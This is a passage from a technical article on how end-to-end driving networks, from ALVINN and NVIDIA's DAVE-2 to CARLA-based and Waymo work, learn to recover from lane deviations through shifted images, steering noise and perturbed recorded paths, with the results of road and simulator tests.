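If the program has shifted the van sideways by $s$ and turned it by an angle $\theta$, the sideways distance to the target is

$$d=\cos\theta\,(d_p+s+l\tan\theta),\qquad d_p=r_p-\sqrt{r_p^2-l^2}$$

Here $r_p$ is the radius of the arc the person was driving, and $d_p$ is the target's sideways distance from the line straight ahead of the real van. On a straight road with the wheel held straight, $d_p$ is zero. If the copy is also not rotated, $d$ equals the shift $s$.

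At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a look-ahead of 2.3 seconds is 31.9 m. For a van 1 m off-centre and parallel to the road, the radius is

$$r=\frac{31.9^2+1^2}{2\times1}\approx511\text{ m}$$

Pomerleau compared the method with an experiment by Reid, Solowka and Billing, in which people at this speed responded to a 1 m displacement with turning radii between 511 and 1,194 m. The formula gives a radius near the tight end of that range. For a 1 degree heading error, the formula gives about 915 m, and people's responses ranged from 719 to 970 m. The thesis prints 594 m and 945 m for the two cases, but the formula doesn't give these figures with the stated speed and look-ahead.

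On the motorway, he set the look-ahead to 45 m for a speed of 50 mph (80 km/h). A van 1 m off-centre must then follow an arc with a radius of 1,013 m, which is almost the same correction as in the earlier example, where the policy settled 0.2 m from the centre. The rotated copies help the network straighten the van in time. If the van is 1 m too far right but already points 1.3 degrees back to the left, it is heading for the target, so the formula gives a straight path.

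The required steering is much sharper at low speed because the target is closer. At 5 mph with a look-ahead of 2.5 seconds, a shift of 0.6 m needs a turn with a radius of about 26 m. The sharpest turn the network could output usually had a radius of 30 m. The program discarded any copy that needed a tighter turn and chose another shift and rotation. This removed unlikely situations, such as a van far off to one side and pointing sharply outward, so the network never learned to recover from them.

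The formula can't correct the driver's own mistakes. If the driver's attention lapses and the van points at the verge for a moment, the target is on the verge too, and the network learns from all 14 copies to steer there.

### Five minutes of training

Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 training examples to deal with the long runs of similar images. In each cycle, the computer took one camera image, made the 14 copies and replaced 15 old examples with the 15 new ones. It then trained the network once on all 200. After about 50 cycles, the network could drive.

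Training took about five minutes, while a person drove the van roughly 540 m at about 4 mph (6 km/h). The network received only about 50 real images and 700 altered copies. It could then drive the training road, including parts it had never seen, at up to the van's top speed of 20 mph.

The details differ between publications, and the 1990 and 1991 papers are easy to confuse because both describe 14 copies and a buffer of 200.

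| | Pomerleau, 1990 | Pomerleau, 1991 | Pomerleau, 1992 thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | random, up to 1.25 m each way | seven steps of 0.25 m each way, up to 1.75 m | random, up to 0.6 m each way |
| Rotation | random, up to 6 degrees each way | none | random, up to 6 degrees each way |
| Old examples replaced | those with steering closest to the new ones | the 10 with the lowest error and 5 at random | those whose removal brings the average steering closest to straight ahead |
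| Training | about 50 cycles in five minutes | about 50 cycles in five minutes | about 100 cycles in four minutes |

Pomerleau may not have developed these rules in the order he published them. In his thesis, he presents the lowest-error rule as an earlier attempt that he replaced with one based on steering direction. Removing the examples that the network already handles well leaves more room for difficult ones, but it also keeps the driver's mistakes. If the driver briefly steers the wrong way, the network's error on that example stays high, so the example stays in the buffer until the network learns to copy the mistake. The five random removals were meant to clear out such examples. Balancing left and right turns was simpler and relied only on the two being about equally common in the long run.

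### Tests on the road

The thesis reports a closed-loop test of three networks on a paved cycle path. Pomerleau trained each one on a 150 m stretch that ended in a long right turn, then let it drive a different 100 m stretch at 4 mph. All three received the same number of training images.

| Training | Average position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | drove off the right side of the road | – |
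| Shifted copies, no buffer | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| Shifted copies and buffer | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

The test doesn't show how much the added recoveries contributed by themselves, because Pomerleau did not test a network that had the buffer but no shifted copies. He attributes the first network's failure to the long right turn at the end of its training, which gave it too many similar images. The shifted copies reduced that problem too, because they added other steering directions to the mix.

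The second network offers some evidence that a policy can recover from positions outside its training examples. The average and spread of its position together imply a typical distance of 0.69 m from the centre, so at times it must have been farther out than the largest shift in its training images, 0.6 m. It still followed the road to the end of the test.

In another test, the van dripped a trail of water from the middle of its rear axle, and Pomerleau measured the distance between the trail and paint marks along the road centre. Over three runs of 140 m at 5 mph, a network with both the shifted copies and the buffer averaged 6.9 cm from the centre. The person who had trained it averaged 5.7 cm on the same stretch. The path had fewer fallen leaves than in the earlier test, which may be why the network did so much better. Both results come from one narrow path at little more than walking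 pace.

He did this because he thought it wasn't enough to compare the network's steering with the driver's on recorded images, for much the same reasons that later researchers gave against open-loop tests. He also noted that the driver isn't always right.

### Landmarks that misled the network

Shifting the images did not prevent the network from relying on the wrong part of the scene. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a clear ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. An examination of its hidden units showed that it had learned only weak signs of the road and steered mostly by the ditch.

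The shifted copies could not correct this, because in every one the ditch moved with the road, stayed on its right, and remained a reliable guide to the correct steering. The network needed examples from another road, or from the same road driven in the other direction.

A similar problem arose on the motorway, where ALVINN trained over two miles of road with grass on the left. Pomerleau found that the network estimated its position largely from the size of the grass patch in the upper left corner of the image. On 32 test images in which a guardrail hid the grass, its average steering error was more than twice that on the full set of 180. ALVINN drove about four miles before a concrete barrier on a bridge made it swerve so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

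He argued that a longer training drive would not necessarily have helped, because grass is a good guide to steering over many miles of motorway and the few images from bridges would add little to the total error.

He first tried adding random noise to every pixel, which made the steering worse. The noise hid the thin lane lines but left the large patch of grass visible, so the network relied on the grass even more. He then had a program change the brightness of whole patches of the image or add new patches, mostly towards the upper corners, where guardrails and passing cars appear. The program did this three out of every four times it showed the network a training image. After this training, the network's error was about the same on the guardrail images as on the others.

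In its best run, the new network drove 21.2 miles (34 km) on the same motorway without human intervention, after training on two miles of it. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1992) reports that it reached 55 mph. The run ended when the network could not handle a change in the road's width. Two other runs ended after a little over 10 miles. Pomerleau trained a separate network for each kind of road and developed ways of choosing between them during the drive.

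## NVIDIA's lane-following system of 2016

In 2016, NVIDIA ran a car on public roads using a network trained much like ALVINN, on human steering and shifted camera images. The company called the system DAVE-2 and later PilotNet. It used far more data and computing power than ALVINN, and real side cameras supplied some of the off-centre views.

### DAVE, the off-road robot

A small team built the first DAVE, a model truck 50 cm long, for the US military research agency DARPA. LeCun, Muller and colleagues described it in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2005). A person wearing video goggles steered the truck by joystick through parks, gardens and construction sites, while a computer recorded the steering and the images from two forward cameras. The network learned from 95,000 pairs of images to steer left or right. The driver kept going straight until an obstacle was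 close and then turned away, so the recordings contained many examples of the correction the robot needed most.

In 35.8% of frames from recordings held back from training, the network disagreed with the human about whether to go left, right or straight. LeCun and colleagues considered this figure misleading because a robot can often pass an obstacle on either side, and because a turn that starts slightly earlier or later than the human's counts as an error. They compared the network's steering with the driver's over 8,000 frames and concluded that the robot would have hit very few obstacles.

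That judgement was still open-loop, and it may have been too favourable. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reports that DAVE averaged about 20 m between crashes in complex surroundings, or about ten seconds of driving at its usual speed of 2 m/s.

In January 2004, the team also let the trained network drive while a person recorded the correct steering. According to Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the retrained robot drove straight and almost never avoided an obstacle. The person's steering had differed from the network's only when the network made a mistake, so most of the 24,000 frames taught it to go straight. A second attempt gave weight mainly to the frames in which the person had intervened, and it worked better, but not as well as training on human driving alone.

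### The recordings and the network

By 28 March 2016, Bojarski and colleagues had collected about 72 hours of driving data for DAVE-2. They recorded most of it in central New Jersey, by day and night, in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. They asked the drivers to stay attentive but otherwise drive as usual.

NVIDIA's researchers kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane. This removed the misleading steering of lane changes, but also most of the real images taken near a lane line, so the network depended on artificial images for those positions. They used ten frames a second because frames closer together in time are nearly identical. They also included a higher proportion of curves in the training data than is found on the road, to stop the network from favouring straight steering.

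The network had about 250,000 parameters. Its first layers were convolutional, meaning they slid small filters across the image and used the same parameters at every position. The later layers combined the results into a single number, $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres. Driving straight has an infinite radius, which a network can't output, but $1/r$ is then zero. A left turn with a 500 m radius gives −0.002, and the same turn to the right gives +0.002. Unlike a steering-wheel angle, this number doesn't depend on the distance between a car's axles or on its steering ratio.

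NVIDIA confirmed in the discussion below its *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that DAVE-2 based each output on only the current camera frame and that the car's standard adaptive cruise control set the speed. DAVE's developers had also used single frames, to keep the network from copying the current turn.

### Three cameras and shifted images

Bojarski and colleagues wrote that a network trained only on human driving would let the car drift slowly off the road. To supply examples of recovery, they mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the centre camera would have recorded if the car had been further to the left or right. After training, the network used only the centre camera.

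*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early trial of this idea, in which a network learned to recognize which of three cameras on a car's bonnet had taken an image. This showed that a network could detect a sideways shift from the image.

The side cameras provided only two fixed shifts and no rotations. For all other views, a program altered the image from the nearest camera. Like Pomerleau's program for ALVINN, it assumed flat ground, and it treated everything above the horizon as infinitely far away.

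If a camera is at height $h$ above the road and has a focal length of $f$ pixels, a point on the road at distance $Z$ appears $fh/Z$ pixels below the horizon. Moving the camera sideways by $s$ moves the point $fs/Z$ pixels across the image. The ratio of this movement to the point's distance below the horizon is $s/h$, so the program can shift each row of pixels in proportion to its distance below the horizon, without using $Z$. For a camera 1.5 m above the road and a shift of 0.5 m, each row moves by a third of its distance below the horizon. To imitate a small rotation, the program moved all pixels sideways by the same amount.

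As with ALVINN, objects that rise above the ground appeared distorted. The researchers thought these distortions were not a big problem for training.

The researchers drew each shift and rotation at random from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers. The 2020 report gives a typical standard deviation of 20 cm for a human's position in the lane, so the standard deviation of the artificial shifts would have been about 40 cm. About 1.2% of the shifts would then be at least 1 m. Altering every frame from 72 hours of driving once would produce about 32,000 such views, compared with the 1.5 frames estimated earlier for ordinary wandering. The real number was probably different, since the researchers discarded some recordings and did not report how many altered copies they made.

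The training target for each altered image was the steering that would return the car to the desired position and heading in two seconds. This steering depends on the car's speed, which the network did not receive. Pomerleau's formula for an arc back to the middle of the road gives a rough estimate of the effect of speed. For a car 1 m off centre at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the arc reaches the middle 30 m ahead and has a radius of about 450 m. At 30 m/s, it reaches the middle 60 m ahead and has a radius of about 1,800 m.

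A reader of NVIDIA's page asked how the network could find the right radius without the speed as an input, but nobody replied. If the two speeds were equally common on roads that looked the same, the output with the lowest squared error would be the average of the two values of $1/r$. This gives a radius of about 720 m, which is too gentle for the slower car and 2.5 times too sharp for the faster one. In practice, the network could partly infer the speed from the type of road. It also computed a new steering command for every frame, so a correction didn't have to be exact to bring the car back.

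### A simulator made from recorded video

Before each road test, Bojarski and colleagues tested the network in a simulator that used the same method of altering images. The test recordings covered about three hours and 100 miles of driving. The simulator worked as follows:

1. People marked the lane centre for each frame of the recorded video, because the human driver had not always been there.
2. The program altered the first frame to correct for the driver's distance from the centre and passed it to the network.
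3. The network output a steering command, and a mathematical model of the car calculated the resulting position and heading.
4. The program altered the next recorded frame to show the view from there, and the network steered again.
5. If the car was more than 1 m from the lane centre, the program counted an intervention and put the car back in the centre, pointing the right way.

The researchers expressed the result of this closed-loop test as a percentage that they called autonomy:

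$$\text{autonomy}=\left(1-\frac{6n}{t}\right)\times100$$

Here $n$ is the number of interventions and $t$ is the length of the test in seconds. Each intervention counts as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, the time the researchers assumed a person would need to take control, re-centre the car and switch the system back on. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore give an autonomy of 90%.

A high autonomy percentage can still mean frequent failures. An autonomy of 98% corresponds to one intervention every five minutes. Even at 99.9%, someone would have to take over every 100 minutes.

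### Results on the road

On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands, DAVE-2 steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. A person had to steer at junctions because the system had no route planning and couldn't start a turn. DAVE-2 also drove 10 miles (16 km) on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway with several lanes, without a takeover.

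On the road, Bojarski and colleagues measured the share of time during which the system was steering, which was 98%. A single takeover lasting a minute lowers that share as much as ten lasting six seconds each, so the number of times the safety driver stepped in can't be calculated from it. Under the simulator's formula, which counts every takeover as six seconds, 98% would mean one takeover every five minutes.

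The parkway drive is also weak evidence of reliability. In 2020, Bojarski and colleagues reported that early versions of PilotNet had averaged about 10 km between takeovers in the centre lane of the same highway. If takeovers came at random at that rate, the chance of driving 16 km without one would be $e^{-1.6}$, or about 20%. The average may come from a slightly different version of the system, but a single drive of this length can't show that the 2016 car was much more reliable than that.

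PilotNet improved greatly in the following years. According to NVIDIA's *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System*, by mid-2020 it could steer for an average of about 500 km on highways between takeovers, using one forward camera and no map. This figure excludes places where highways split or merge. The report also describes a trip of about 1,300 km from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain, with one takeover on the highway.

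These results can't show how much the shifted images helped, because the developers had changed most of the system by then. They trained a different type of network on millions of frames. The network output a path rather than $1/r$, and a separate controller followed that path. The controller could allow for the car's handling and the slope of the road, which affect how the car moves in response to a given steering command.

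### Tests with and without altered images

The 2016 paper does not compare DAVE-2 with a network trained without shifted images, so it does not test the claim that such a network would let the car drift. The claim was plausible, and Pomerleau had found something similar.

The 2020 report includes a partial comparison of training with and without rotated images. Before NVIDIA had a car that a computer could steer, the team tested its network on a bicycle path with a Husky, a small wheeled robot. The training data included sideways shifts but no rotations. The robot followed the path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The team suspected that the network could correct a wrong position but not a wrong heading. After they added rotated images, the robot could drive on the path.

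This is useful evidence from real driving, and it supports a specific explanation. But the team did not report how many runs or failures there were, and the robot steered by turning its wheels at different speeds, unlike the car that recorded the data. Both versions of the network were also trained on shifted images, so the trial doesn't show how a network trained without them would drive.

Chen, Li and Huang (2018) made the full comparison in simulation in *Building an Autonomous Lane Keeping Simulator Using Real-World Data and End-to-End Learning*. They used nearly two hours of highway driving to train a network based on PilotNet's design. For a second version, they added ten altered copies of each frame, with random shifts of up to 1 m and rotations of up to 6 degrees either way. A control program calculated the steering that would bring the car back. Both networks then steered through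 nearly an hour of other recordings in a simulator much like NVIDIA's.

| | With altered images | Recorded images only |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (more than 1 m from the recorded path) | 9 | 98 |
| Autonomy | 98.32% | 82.09% |
| Average distance from the recorded path | 0.22 m | 0.27 m |
| Average steering-wheel error | 0.304° | 0.312° |
| Standard deviation of steering-wheel error | 1.60° | 1.20° |

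The network trained without altered images failed about every 33 seconds, and the one trained with them failed about every six minutes. Their average steering errors were almost the same, and the errors of the network that failed more often varied less. Chen and colleagues concluded that steering error is a poor way to judge lane keeping.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the simulator produces altered images as soon as the simulated car leaves the recorded path. One network had trained on hundreds of thousands of such images and the other on none. Some of the 98 failures may therefore have come from unfamiliar distortions rather than unfamiliar positions in the lane. On a real road, the second network would still reach off-centre positions it had not trained on, but the images would not be distorted in this way.

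### Distortions that gave away the answer

The distortions can also make a network look better in simulation than it is. In mid-2019, PilotNet's average distance between failures kept rising in the simulator while its driving on real roads became less stable. The developers found a clue when they accidentally included recordings of lane changes in the tests and networks trained only to stay in a lane followed the human driver perfectly into the next one.

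The networks had learned to steer by the distortions. An image taken from the human's path needs no alteration, and the distortion grows with the imagined car's distance from that path. At the time, the training target was also the human's path, so a network could steer correctly by reducing the distortion, without using the lane lines. This worked in the simulator, which produced the same distortions, but not on the road. ALVINN had learned to steer by the streaks in its shifted images for much the same reason. NVIDIA's networks also steered by the distortions in synthetic images of a perfectly flat world, apparently because of pixel changes too subtle for people to notice.

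Bojarski and colleagues devised a test for the problem. A person drove the same stretch of highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. The network then drove both recordings in the simulator. A network that steered by the road should take the same position in the lane both times. If the human drove 1 m to the left and then 1 m to the right, and the network drove 0.5 m to the left and then 0.5 m to the right, it scored 50%. A score of 0% meant that the human's position had no effect.

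Networks trained to follow the human's path often scored above 50%. The developers then had people mark the lane edges in the training recordings and used the line midway between them as the target. Because the human drivers had wandered around this line, the distortion no longer revealed the distance to the target. Scores fell below 5%. The developers also reported excellent driving on the road but gave no figure for this comparison.

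Chen and colleagues used the recorded path both as the training target and as the lane centre in their tests. NVIDIA later found inflated scores under these conditions, so the network with only nine failures might have done worse on a real road. The Husky trial doesn't have this problem, because the robot's camera images were real. Together, the two experiments make it likely that shifted and rotated images help a car stay in its lane, but they don't establish by how much.

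### What altered images can't supply

Altering an image can change the car's apparent position but not its speed. The recordings contain no examples of a car entering a bend too fast because of a policy's mistake, and shifting the camera view can't create them. DAVE-2 did not need such examples because its network did not control speed. A policy that also controls the accelerator and brake would need them from another source.

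As in any replayed log, other road users also move just as they did in the recording. The training target doesn't account for them, since it only steers the car back to its intended path. NVIDIA's simulator had the same limits, and its car could take an exit only if the human driver had taken it.

Altered images also do not prepare a network for new surroundings. Just before Christmas 2016, the team trained PilotNet for a demonstration on a closed course in Las Vegas, during unusually rainy weather. When the sun came out, the car drove worse, and after the organizers changed the fences and banners around the course, it failed to stay in its lane. The team recorded more driving in the new conditions and retrained the network on site. The car then drove well throughout the event.

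## Recoveries added on purpose, by disturbing the driver or the recording

Altered camera images can show a network the view from the edge of the lane, even though no car drove there. Developers can also disturb the expert's driving while recording it, or change the recorded path afterwards and calculate how the car would return. Both methods let them choose what the data contains rather than rely on what a careful driver happens to do.

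Pomerleau rejected the simplest way to add recoveries, having ALVINN's driver swerve on purpose, because the network would also learn to swerve unless someone turned off learning during each swerve. If a computer does the swerving, the log can record the computer's steering separately from the driver's.

### Noise added to the steering

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, used this method in the CARLA simulator and on a model truck. They had already fitted side cameras, much as NVIDIA had, but found that the resulting policies were not robust enough. They therefore recorded part of the data as follows:

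1. A person drove normally.
2. The computer added a triangular signal to the steering, which rose steadily and then fell back to zero.
3. The car received the sum of the two and drifted off course.
4. The driver noticed and steered back.
5. The training data kept the driver's own steering, without the added signal.

In one recorded example, the car drifted to the right for about a second before the driver reacted, and the correction took another second and a half. The added signal had to keep the same direction for a while to cause such a drift.

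The driver's steering is an imperfect training target. Before the driver reacts, the log pairs frames of a drifting car with steering that doesn't correct the drift. Once the driver reacts, they have to cancel the remaining noise as well as bring the car back. Suppose the noise turns the wheel 3 degrees to the right and the car needs 2 degrees to the left. The driver steers 5 degrees left, and the log records that value, although a policy driving without noise should steer only 2 degrees left.

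"Conditional" in the paper's title refers to a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", which the network received along with the image and the speed. Each command selected a separate final part of the network. A network trained without commands completed only 20% of its trips in the training town.

The training data for CARLA came from two hours of human driving in one town, with noise added for about 12 minutes of that time. Codevilla and colleagues tested each network on 50 trips of at least 1 km in that town and 50 in a new one. The one-fifth-scale truck was trained on two hours of remote-controlled driving and then followed a residential route with 14 junctions.

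| Training | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town | Truck: takeovers per run | Truck: missed turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88% | 64% | 0.67 | 0% |
| Without the noisy recordings | 56% | 22% | 8.67 | 24.4% |
| Without random changes to brightness, blur and the like | 80% | 0% | 39 | 73% |

These results fit the distinction between shift that the policy causes and shift from outside. In the familiar town, leaving out the noisy recordings lowered performance by 32 percentage points, while leaving out the image changes lowered it by only 8. In the new town, where everything looked different, the image changes mattered more. The truck results are averages of three runs, except for the last row, which comes from a single run because the team feared breaking the truck.

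Twelve minutes of driving with added noise was enough for a large effect. A short session was useful because the driver found strong noise "quite exhausting". *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, also used about 14 hours of human driving with added noise. Later projects, such as *Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) and *End-to-End Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-Learning* (2024), used CARLA's built-in autopilot to make the corrections.

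### Matching the noise to the policy's errors

Noise helps most if it takes the expert to the states that the policy's own errors will lead to. With too little noise, the recordings hardly change. With too much, they fill up with states the policy never reaches. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, proposed a way to set the amount:

1. Record some demonstrations with an initial level of noise.
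2. Train a policy on them.
3. Measure how far the policy's actions differ from the expert's in the recorded states.
4. Set the noise to the same size as these differences, then rescale it to match a guess at the final policy's error.
5. Record more demonstrations with the new noise, retrain on all the data, and repeat if necessary.

For steering alone, the third step gives the variance

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\bigr)^2$$

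averaged over the recorded runs. Here $\hat\pi(x_t)$ is the current policy's steering in state $x_t$ and $\pi^*(x_t)$ is the expert's. With several controls, a covariance matrix takes the place of the variance, so that the noise also reproduces errors that tend to occur together, such as steering left while braking too hard.

The noise has to be rescaled because it should imitate the final policy's errors, and that policy doesn't exist until the recording is over. In a test with a real robot, Laskey and colleagues assumed that the final policy's squared error would be three times the measured one. If the measured steering error were typically 1 degree, the noise would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, degrees.

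DART matches the size of the errors but not how long they last. As in the earlier motorway example, a persistent steering error takes a car much farther off its line than random errors of the same size. DART draws new noise at every decision, so before any rescaling it would make the car drift less. The triangular signal used in CARLA imitates a persistent error better, but its size is set by hand.

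A theorem in the paper limits the covariate shift, defined as the difference between the policy's total error on its own runs and on the noisy recordings. If the error at each decision lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{shift}\le T\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the policy's runs differ from those of the noisy expert's runs. Without noise, the divergence is infinite as soon as the policy does something the expert never would. Laskey and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise lowers the limit, but this is weak support for any particular amount of noise, since any finite number is lower than infinity. The shift can't exceed $T$ in any case, so the limit is informative only when the divergence is below 2.

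The experiments did not involve driving. In four simulated walking and running tasks, DART did as well as DAgger, which collects expert labels on the policy's own runs. In the hardest task, which used a humanoid figure, noise reduced the expert's reward during recording by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. Four people then taught a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. The robot succeeded in 79% of trials with DART and 49% with ordinary behavioural cloning. When the team doubled the assumed error, success was 72%. The people may have found the stronger noise hard to handle, but the difference between 79% and 72% is small enough to be chance.

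### What theory promises for simple noise

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, argue that the noise doesn't need to be matched to the policy. They prove that adding noise of a fixed size, equally strong in every control, to part of the expert's demonstrations can prevent errors from growing exponentially. This method doesn't require the expert to label the policy's own driving.

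The result assumes that the expert recovers from disturbances. Suppose the expert drives from two different starting states, $x_1$ and $x_1'$. The distance between the two runs must then shrink according to

$$\|x_t-x_t'\|\le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-x_1'\|$$

where $C$ is at least 1 and $\rho$ is less than 1. The effect of a disturbance to the controls must fade in the same way. With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, two cars that start 1 m apart in the same lane are at most 12 cm apart after 20 decisions, or two seconds at ten decisions a second.

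This guarantee covers systems that are unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues had proved that, for such systems, no training method can always avoid exponential error growth using undisturbed recordings, so a solution has to change the data. Noise works because it enters through the same controls as the policy's errors. Without having to reach every possible state, it pushes the system in the directions in which those errors could build up, and the recordings then show how the expert responds.

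In simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that simple noise, if strong enough, matched DAgger and DART on a running figure and was more reliable than both on a humanoid. Untuned noise had done poorly in the 2017 experiments, but it had a standard deviation of 1 in every control, which may have been the wrong amount. The theory removes the need to match the noise to each new policy, but not the need to choose its size.

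The theory's conditions are also easier to meet when the expert is a program rather than a person. The expert must always act the same way in the same state, and the policy must receive the exact state instead of camera images. A person reacts late, gets tired and steers against the noise. The DART paper acknowledges that its analysis, too, assumes the noise doesn't affect the expert's actions.

### Who bears the risk

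A poor correction hurts nobody in CARLA, but on a public road it would put the driver, any passengers and the people in nearby cars at risk, and those in nearby cars would not have agreed to it.

If a car is travelling at 30 m/s in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, added noise that steers it onto an arc with a radius of 900 m for one second leaves it half a metre off centre and moving sideways at 1 m/s. The driver in the CARLA example took about that long to react. Even if the noise stops after that second, a car 1.8 m wide reaches the lane line in another 0.35 seconds. A smaller disturbance would be safer, but the recorded positions would be ones that drivers already reach by ordinary wandering.

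Some recoveries cannot responsibly be recorded in real traffic, however weak the added noise. For example, researchers cannot delay the brakes behind a lorry or steer towards a cyclist to record how the driver avoids a collision.

On a closed track, where the public is not in danger, the driver can also park the car near the lane line, pointing outwards, then start the recording and drive back to the middle. The log contains no swerve, and engineers can plan the starting positions in advance. For example, nine offsets and seven headings would give 63 starts on each stretch of road.

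However, starting the car from rest only produces recoveries at low speed, and the right correction depends on speed. To record a recovery at 100 km/h, the driver must first swerve at that speed with the recording off. A track also has few kinds of road and none of the usual traffic, so the recoveries are recorded in surroundings unlike those of ordinary driving.

### New paths calculated from old recordings

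Changing a recorded path on a computer puts nobody at risk. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, did this at Waymo with about 26 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. A separate system detected the car's surroundings, and a program drew them as an overhead picture with the road, the traffic lights, the intended route and boxes for other road users. The network received this picture instead of camera images and produced a path. If the developers moved the car in the recording, the program could redraw the picture exactly, without the distortions of a shifted camera image.

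They disturbed a recorded path in these steps:

1. Keep the start and end of the path.
2. Move the car's position at the midpoint by up to 0.5 m along each axis, and turn it by up to 60 degrees.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the start, the new midpoint and the end.
4. Discard the result if it curves too sharply for a car.
5. Use the first half as the car's past and train the network to output the second half, which leads back to the recorded path.

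These examples counted only a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network would not learn to imitate the disturbances. Some of the new paths hit other cars or left the road. The developers kept them and added penalties to the loss whenever the car's predicted position overlapped an obstacle or the area off the road. With real recordings alone, these penalties would have had little effect once the network learned to stay close to the human's path.

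In one closed-loop test, the simulated car approached a bend from 20 starting states with various offsets, headings and speeds. The network trained only on recorded driving never recovered. With disturbed paths added to the training data, it recovered in the half of the cases with lower speeds. It recovered in all 20 when the developers also added the penalties and gave imitation less weight.

The network trained only on recorded driving nevertheless passed all 20 simple lane-following tests, as did the others. It could stay in its lane from a normal start but could not recover from a bad one. The lane-following results are evidence that a cloned policy does not always drift off course, at least when it receives the road as an exact drawing.

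When the simulated car had to pass a parked one, the networks trained with and without disturbed paths both collided about half the time. Only the final version reduced collisions to 10%. In a random half of its training examples, it ignored the human's path and learned from the penalties alone. That version also drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues give no figures for its performance and say that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning programs.

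### Disturbed paths with camera images

*SimScale* applies the same idea to planners that use cameras. It rebuilds recorded scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which can produce realistic images from new positions. In each scene, a program then drives the car along a different path for four seconds. The path's endpoint can be up to 2 m to the side of the recorded one and up to 20 m ahead or behind, with the heading up to 20 degrees off. This adds errors in how far the car has travelled along the road, which shifted camera images can't supply.

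An artificial expert then provides the next four seconds of driving. One version searches about 103,000 human paths for the one that best leads back to where the recorded car was at that time. The other is a planning program that is given the exact positions of all road users and can choose a different route. The researchers discarded paths that broke a traffic rule or failed another safety or comfort check. This left 147,000 scenes with the first expert and 237,000 with the second.

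They added these scenes to about 100,000 real ones and tested the planners on the hard set of NAVSIM's pseudo-simulation, which is scored out of 100.

| Planner | Real scenes only | With returns to the recorded drive | With paths from the planning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller version | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger version | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

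The planning program scored only 51.3, so its paths were far from perfect examples. GTRS-Dense, which works by scoring thousands of possible paths, may not need them. Its larger version reached 48.0 when it learned only from automatic scores in the simulated scenes.

The larger version also scored higher when the other vehicles in its training scenes reacted to the disturbed car. It scored 46.7 after training on 120,000 such scenes, and 45.6 after training on 141,000 scenes in which the other vehicles did not react.

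Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the images, because the test's off-course views were made with the same technique as the added training scenes. The gains were smaller, between 0.5 and 2.9 points, on a separate test with 12,146 real scenes. Familiarity with artificial images can't explain those gains because the test uses only real ones, but every plan in it starts from a position that a human driver reached.

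### Recovery without planned recoveries

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, reports a possible counterexample to the need for deliberately added recoveries. Kieto trained a small network on 3.3 hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot, with no shifted images and no recordings made to teach recovery. Kieto saw the network leave the lane or the road, steer back and carry on. It also drove for hours on empty roads without a collision.

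The data did include small disturbances, though. To vary the routes, Kieto started each of the 448 recordings with the car up to 0.25 m to the side and turned by up to 3 degrees. The sideways shifts are no larger than a human driver's ordinary wandering, but 3 degrees is a large heading error for a car that is staying in its lane, and moves it sideways at 0.42 m/s at the recordings' target speed of 29 km/h. The autopilot's corrections from these starts may have helped the network recover from farther out, but Kieto presents this only as a hypothesis.

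The network's input also included 25 points along the lane centre, which a camera alone would not provide. They were calculated from the simulator's map and the car's exact position, so they directly showed where the lane was even if the car was 2 m off course. The points were visible as coloured marks in the training images. Steering towards them could be enough for a recovery, whatever the network had learned from the images.

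Kieto separates measurements from observations. The measurements, such as an average steering error of 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, are all open-loop and come from later parts of the same recordings used for training. The long drives, the recoveries and the driving in an unfamiliar town are observations, with no count of successes and failures. Kieto proposes a proper test, with starts up to 3 m off centre and 30 degrees off course, which has not yet been run. The study therefore shows that recovery can happen without examples of large deviations, but not how often it happens or whether a network without the lane points could recover.

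### Guessing the errors in advance

Developers must decide beforehand which mistakes to prepare for, whether they disturb the driver or the recording. Bansal and colleagues chose displacements of 0.5 m, and the SimScale team chose 2 m. Steering noise produces few examples of a car going too fast, and it did not solve the inertia problem in the NoCrash experiments.

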